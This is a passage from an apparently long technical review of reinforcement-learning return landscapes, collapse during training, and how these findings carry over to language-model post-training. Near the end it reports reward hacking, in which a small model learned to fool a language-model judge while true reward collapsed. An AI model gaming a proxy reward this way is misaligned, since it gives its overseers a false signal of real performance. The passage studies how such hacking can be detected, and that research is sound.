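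The estimated difference in flatness between methods also depends on how flatness is defined. Nisioti and colleagues found that neighbourhoods from evolution strategies were between 2.2 and 5.7 times as wide as PPO's, depending on how much return the definition of width required perturbed policies to lose and how many had to lose it. They also excluded 27% of PPO's checkpoints on the last five tasks because those checkpoints had not solved the task, so the comparison doesn't cover failed policies.

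*SHAPO* (2026) applies the same idea to safe exploration, where an agent must avoid dangerous actions while it learns. It shows that optimising for the worst nearby policy is equivalent to a risk-averse objective when the agent is uncertain about its current policy. This is a reason to prefer flat regions during training as well as at the end.

### More entropy helps only up to a point

An entropy bonus like the one in SAC may also help training reach flatter regions, since earlier experiments linked it to smoother landscapes and flatter solutions. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) tested whether it also makes policies robust to noisy observations in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten PPO policies at each of five entropy settings on two chaotic systems, Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky.

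The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, after which every policy optimised the same objective. Any difference at the end must therefore come from where the early bonus had led the policy. The researchers measured robustness by the relative increase in cost when they added noise to the observations:

(J_noisy − J) / J

Here J is the cost without noise, so lower scores are better. If noise raises the cost from 100 to 130, the score is 0.3.

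On Lorenz, policies became more robust as the initial bonus increased. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, robustness improved up to an intermediate setting and then got worse, most clearly at the highest one. With more entropy, the networks' weights shrank on Lorenz, but on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky they shrank and then grew.

The evidence that flatness explains this is indirect. Instead of the curvature of the return, the researchers measured the trace of the Fisher information, which captures how strongly the weights affect the policy's action probabilities. For a Gaussian policy with the same randomness σ in every action, it is the average of

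‖J‖² / σ²

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. Doubling σ cuts this number to a quarter even if the policy's mean actions don't change. The less robust policies tended to have higher values, but a low value could mean that the policy is more random, that its actions depend less on its weights, or both. Neither implies that the return is flat.

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues also measured how much the policy's action probabilities changed from one update to the next. On Lorenz, the changes were largest at the two lowest entropy-bonus settings. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, they were largest with no bonus and with the largest one. A moderate bonus may therefore make policy updates smaller, but the researchers did not report whether it prevented drops in return.

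### Robust training can make the landscape rougher

Adversarial training aims directly for robustness, but it can lower the return a policy earns when it isn't under attack. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary PPO with a version trained against an adversary that slightly alters each observation to reduce the return as much as possible. In the table, the worst return is the lowest average return under six kinds of attack. The last column in each half is for BARPO, the researchers' own method.

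| Task | Normal: PPO | Normal: adversarial | Normal: BARPO | Worst: PPO | Worst: adversarial | Worst: BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 3,684 | 79 | 1,001 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 4,732 | 336 | 1,270 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | 4,837 | −213 | 1,079 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | 5,024 | −3,107 | 1,648 | 2,825 |

Adversarial training greatly improved the worst results but cut the normal return by 32% to 72%. In the researchers' theoretical setting, the adversary can't change which action is best, so the same policy is optimal with or without it. They therefore attribute the lower return to difficulty in finding that policy. The adversary sharply lowers the objective wherever a policy is fragile, which creates valleys between good policies. In a small example that they could map completely, about a third of starting policies ended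 at a poor solution.

BARPO uses an adversary that changes the policy's action probabilities as much as possible, rather than one that minimizes its return. It also mixes in PPO's ordinary objective. Its normal returns were close to PPO's or better, and its worst returns were higher than those from adversarial training on every task. This supports the idea that an overly strong adversary obstructs training, although a weaker adversary could also help by producing better experience to learn from.

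These results show that a method can produce a more robust policy while making its own objective harder to optimise, so a robust final policy is poor evidence of steady training. They don't show whether the final policies sit in flatter regions, because the attacks change observations, not parameters.

### Collapse during training remains untested

The table separates what each group found about the three kinds of stability.

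| Study | Spread or flatness | Collapses during training | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahn and colleagues, rejection | Lower LTP after 40 steps | Not tested | Not tested |
| Jabs and colleagues, kurtosis penalty | Narrower spread on three of four tasks | Not counted | Similar return |
| Lee and Yoon, SAM | Lower curvature | Not counted | Higher return, more robust |
| Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues, entropy | Indirect measure only | Not counted | More robust up to a point |
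| Li and colleagues, adversarial training | Not measured for parameter changes | Not counted | More robust, lower return |

Remedies from Kumar and colleagues, Moalla and colleagues, and Dohare and colleagues did prevent lasting collapse, but none of these groups measured the returns of neighbouring policies, so their results don't show whether the remedies moved policies to smoother regions.

An experiment could connect the two kinds of evidence by training one group of runs normally, a second with rejection, and a third with the same share of updates rejected at random, then counting lasting collapses in each group. If random rejection worked equally well, the benefit would come from changing the policy less often rather than from avoiding fragile regions.

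Ten seeds per task would be far too few to detect a change in the collapse rate. If 20% of ordinary runs collapsed and rejection halved that rate, each group would need about 200 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sampling alternative updates throughout that many runs would take a huge amount of computation, so SAM or the kurtosis penalty would be more practical to test first. Researchers would still need to measure the LTP at some checkpoints to confirm that any method that reduced collapse also made the neighbourhoods smoother.

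## Whether the findings carry over to language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models after pretraining, in which the models learn from large amounts of text. The policy chooses the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one answer to a prompt. These runs can collapse too, but most of the landscape measurements described so far come from small networks that control simulated robots.

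### What changes when the policy is a language model

A language model usually gets one reward, at the end of its answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer and typically gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the return is that single number.

A robot can lose most of its return by tripping once, whereas a wrong token spoils only one of the many answers that make up a language model's score. If a model solves 640 of 800 problems, an update has to break more than 320 of those answers to cut the score by more than half. A drop that large probably requires a change that affects many prompts at once, such as the model no longer writing its answers in the format the checker requires.

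Language models usually pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, which can smooth the return landscape. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, and only the first leads to a right answer. A tiny weight change that swaps these probabilities lowers the expected reward by 0.002. If the model always picks the likelier token, the same change lowers the reward from 1 to 0. A landscape mapped without sampling can therefore look much more jagged than one mapped with sampling.

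The algorithms differ as well. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which is now common, has no critic. It generates several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards R:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Errors in a critic, which Jabs and colleagues proposed as a source of scattered returns, can't affect GRPO. Many runs also subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, so that training maximises

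J(θ) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_start)

The KL divergence measures how much the two models' token probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, an update can improve the training objective while lowering the reward.

### Noise around a pretrained model

A robot's policy normally starts from random weights, while a language model starts from weights that already work. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, examined the surroundings of such starting points in Qwen2.5, a family of language models. They took models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, made 1,000 copies of each with random noise added to the weights (standard deviation 0.005), and tested them on three mathematical reasoning tasks. Their main measure is the solution density:

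δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the accuracy, ε is the noise and m is the minimum gain in accuracy. The density is roughly the opposite of the left-tail probability (LTP), because it counts unusually good neighbours instead of unusually bad ones. It rose steadily with model size. The small models were near local peaks of accuracy, while the large ones had many better models nearby.

Most of these better neighbours improved only on particular tasks. When Gan and Isola tested 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, copies that gained on one task tended to lose on others. So how safe it is to change a language model's weights depends on the task, and a map of the model's neighbourhood made with arithmetic problems may not apply to programming.

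A small experiment suggests that varied pretraining creates these neighbourhoods. Gan and Isola trained simple networks to continue curves and then tested them on a straight line. Noise barely changed the predictions of an untrained network. In a network pretrained on several kinds of curve, noise produced many different continuations, some of them better. A network pretrained only on straight lines was already almost perfect, so noise couldn't help.

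Gan and Isola also used the noise to build a training method. They kept the 50 best noisy copies of the model and had them vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies (ES) for the same training compute, though part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The method doesn't update the model step by step, so its results can't show whether a model with many good neighbours is less likely to collapse during ordinary training.

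### Noise around models during training

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, come closest to repeating the control-task measurements on a language model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with ES, which *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) had already used to fine-tune models of this size. Each iteration tests N noisy copies and then moves the weights by

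Δθ = (α/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where α is the step size, εᵢ is copy i's noise before scaling by σ, and Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds the average. They used 30 copies, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005.

The tasks were 4 × 4 Sudoku and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. At checkpoints 100 iterations apart, the researchers made 300 random perturbations at each of nine sizes, from σ = 0.0001 to 0.002, and scored them on the 800 training problems.

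| Checkpoint | Effect of larger perturbations |
|---|---|
| Before training | Mean reward roughly constant, wider spread |
| Iteration 100 | Clearly lower mean reward |
| Iteration 500 | Lower still. On Sudoku, rewards at σ = 0.001 were several standard deviations below the unperturbed model's |

Training therefore took the model from a point where random changes of that size made fairly little difference to one where almost all of them made it worse. The reward still kept rising, including over long stretches when all 30 copies did worse than the model they came from. On a robot task, the same shift might have looked like a warning of collapse.

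This is possible because the trial perturbations were far longer than the updates. In a model with 7 billion weights, noise with σ = 0.001 has a length of about 84, while the update has a length of about 8. Dailey and colleagues approximate the landscape by a slope plus a downward curvature Q. The average cost of curvature is then

- (σ²/2) × tr(Q) for a noisy copy
- (α²/2N) × tr(Q) for the update

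where tr(Q) adds up the curvature over all directions. With their settings, the update pays only 1/120 of what a copy pays. If noise costs a copy 12 percentage points, it costs the update 0.1 points, which even a small gain along the slope can outweigh.

Estimating an LTP with random noise instead of real PPO updates, as suggested earlier, takes less compute, but the ES runs show that it can be misleading if the noise is much larger than an update. Choosing the perturbation size that looks safest would also have been a mistake. With σ at 0.0001 or 0.00025, more of the perturbed copies beat the current model, but training made less progress because chance differences in score hid the better directions.

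Those chance differences appeared even with token sampling switched off. Along a random line through parameter space, the Sudoku score fluctuated over distances much shorter than the training perturbations. Some of this jaggedness comes from the number of test problems, since one changed answer shifts the score by 2 percentage points with 50 problems but by only 0.125 points with 800. Dailey and colleagues set out to explain why training works, and they did not test whether a steeper landscape around the model leads to collapse later on.

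*Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral AI's reasoning models, maps the reward along the two main directions in which the weights of a 24-billion-parameter model varied during training. Each point on the map averages 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. The reward rose in the direction that made answers longer, until they ran into the length penalty and the maximum length. At a length limit like this, one change could damage many answers at once. But the map covers only the area around the final checkpoint of one run, so it can't show whether reaching such a limit predicts collapse.

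### Flat loss, flat reward and accurate reward

Other studies of language models measure flatness in the training loss. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) combined GRPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which Lee and Yoon had used on robots. When they added noise to the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its GRPO loss on a fixed batch rose by an average of 0.06 with their method and 0.44 without it.

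With 256 attempts per problem, the flatter model found at least one right answer for 67.3% of problems, compared with 64.8% for the other model, but it did not get more answers right at the first attempt (15.2% compared with 15.6%). The average for 256 attempts rose in all six comparisons across two small models and three algorithms, although the 95% intervals overlapped in every one. These results suggest that flatness preserves a variety of answers, but they don't show that it prevents collapse.

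*TuneAhead* (2026) uses a similar noise test to help predict how well full fine-tuning will work. It adds noise to the weights at the end of a short trial run and measures the average rise in loss, which is one input to the prediction. Smaller rises went with smoother loss curves. This is closer to a forecast than the other perturbation studies, but it uses the loss to predict performance rather than using the reward to predict collapse.

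Flatness may also be connected to the accuracy of the reward. When humans or another model judge the answers, training usually relies on a proxy reward, which the policy can learn to exploit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that the proxy is less accurate at sharp peaks. If the true reward changes gradually but two very similar answers get very different proxy rewards, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them.

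The size of the gradient (the gradient norm) reportedly correlates with the accuracy of a reward model trained on human preferences. In another run, a small model learned to fool a language model judging its mathematics. The gradient norm rose as the cheating began, and the true reward collapsed. A map of the proxy reward could have looked excellent throughout, because the policy was still succeeding at the task it was trained on.

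However, the gradient norm measures slope, so it is zero at an exact peak, no matter how sharp the peak is. The proof also assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, which language models don't have, and it doesn't rule out flat regions where the proxy is wrong. The rise in the gradient norm coincided with the cheating, so it may not come early enough to serve as a warning.

### A landscape with plateaus but no traps

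Rubin and Ringel (2026), in *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*, chose a task simple enough that they could analyse its whole landscape. The policy reads T symbols and multiplies them in order, using a fixed multiplication table. It writes one symbol per step and earns a reward of 1 only if the last symbol it writes is correct. With two symbols, the task can be parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

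Their policy is a lookup table rather than a neural network. In the simplest version, each cell holds the probabilities of the next symbol for one combination of step, current input and previously written symbol. The landscape is the expected reward as a function of those probabilities, and it can be calculated exactly.

The analysis borrows from the physics of spin glasses, systems of interacting magnets that can get stuck in many arrangements. A table with one fixed choice in each cell corresponds to one arrangement, and the arrangement's energy is minus the table's expected reward. Rubin and Ringel prove that if each step has its own cells and the inputs are independent and uniformly random, any such table can be turned into a perfect one by changing one cell at a time without ever lowering the reward. Experiments with several wider tables also found no traps.

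Ordinary training still often failed on these landscapes, and parity with eight inputs shows one reason. Its landscape has no valleys to trap the policy, but most of it is flat, so the policy has no slope to follow. Only 128 of the roughly one billion fixed-choice tables are perfect. The paper's counting argument implies that about 98% score exactly one half, because at least one step discards information that the answer needs. In about 88% of tables, at least two steps do this, so changing one cell can't alter the reward.

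Real traps appeared when the researchers changed either assumption. When all steps shared the same cells, most runs met traps, but these lost only a few input combinations. Correlating neighbouring inputs produced traps from only about 12% of starting points, but the losses were much larger. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also reuses its weights at every step, so the proof does not cover it directly.

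The analysis offers three ways to diagnose a stuck policy:

- **Search for an escape.** Change one cell at a time and accept any change that does not lower the reward. If this leads to a better policy, the original was on a plateau and not in a trap.
- **Look for lost information.** Check whether the policy writes the same symbol after inputs that require different ones. Later steps may then be unable to tell them apart.
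- **Compare the loss with its lower limit.** With an entropy bonus of weight τ, a table with separate cells for each step satisfies

−J(π) − τ Σ H(π_c) ≥ −τ log Σ exp(J(σ)/τ)

H(π_c) is the entropy of cell c, and the sum on the right runs over every fixed-choice table σ. If the loss is close to the limit, it can improve little at that τ. A large gap is harder to interpret, because the limit may not be achievable.

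All three checks depend on knowing the table's cells, and no such table exists for a model with billions of weights.

Rubin and Ringel found signs that small transformers share the gentle landscape. They trained a transformer with 791,000 parameters to imitate successive tables along an escape path, then measured the reward along straight lines between the resulting weights. The reward did not fall on 159 of the 180 lines, and it fell by at most 0.002 on the others.

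Transformers learned the task from scratch only when they had a very strong entropy bonus and started training on short inputs. With bonus weights up to 0.1, every run was at chance on inputs of length 8. At 0.3, five of eight runs on one task and three of eight on another passed 95% accuracy. The researchers expect that such a strong bonus would probably damage a pretrained model. Their results also concern policies that never start learning, not ones that learn and then collapse.

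### Cliffs between rewards and policies

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) uses "cliff" to mean a jump in the map from reward functions to optimal policies, not a sharp fall in the return landscape.

Suppose answers A and B both earn a reward of 1, so any mixture of them is optimal. If the reward for one answer rises by 0.001, the only optimal policy is to always give that answer. The optimal behaviour therefore depends completely on which reward rises, but the best return increases only from 1 to 1.001 in either case. Xu proves that the optimal value of an action can change by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in reward, so the return has no cliff here.

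This kind of jump could explain why two runs with almost identical rewards end with different habits, such as showing their reasoning or skipping it, but it can't by itself explain why the return drops during a run with a fixed reward. Xu also proves that an entropy bonus removes the jump. With an entropy weight of 0.1, adding 0.001 to B's reward would raise B's probability only from 50% to about 50.25%.

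### The signs practitioners watch

Practitioners usually monitor quantities that training already produces, which takes far less compute than mapping the return landscape. All of these quantities can also change in a healthy run.

| Sign | Possible problem | Harmless cause of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the token choices falls | The model repeats a few answers | The model has learned which answers work |
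| Rewards for the same prompt stop varying | GRPO has nothing to learn from | The model has mastered the prompt |
| KL divergence from the starting model grows | The model is losing earlier abilities | The model is learning the task |
| Gradient norm rises | The model is exploiting the reward | The new batch contains unfamiliar prompts |

The spread of rewards, for example, can be an ambiguous sign. If GRPO generates six answers to a prompt, all six earn the same reward 53% of the time when the model's success rate is 90%, and equally often when it is 10%. The spread is zero in both cases, so only the average reward distinguishes a prompt the model has mastered from one that is too hard.

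Distance between weights is no substitute for KL divergence. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) proves that ES updates on a flat landscape are random and independent, so the weights drift from their starting point even if the model learns nothing. Dailey and colleagues estimate that their updates moved the weights about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful one.

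Entropy thresholds may not transfer even between datasets. *Magistral* describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same entropy bonus on two datasets. Its entropy fell when it was trained on mathematics alone but exploded when it was trained on a mixture of mathematics and programming. A lower limit on entropy would not have detected the explosion.

The threshold of 0.05 discussed earlier comes from Verma's guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026). The guide lists what to check for each symptom. For example, if entropy collapses and then explodes, it recommends checking entropy, the spread of rewards and the length of answers.

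The guide's evidence is case histories from Verma's own runs on one or a few graphics processors. He links the numbers to records of the runs, which makes them easier to check. But he organises the guide around runs that broke and the fixes that worked, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. The alarm in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* has better support because it passed a small test on new collapses.

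Monitoring the reward isn't enough. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Small tests of accuracy can also mislead. A ranking based on 36 examples changed when he used 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and about 2 with 500, so a small test could easily hide the start of a collapse or suggest one that isn't happening.
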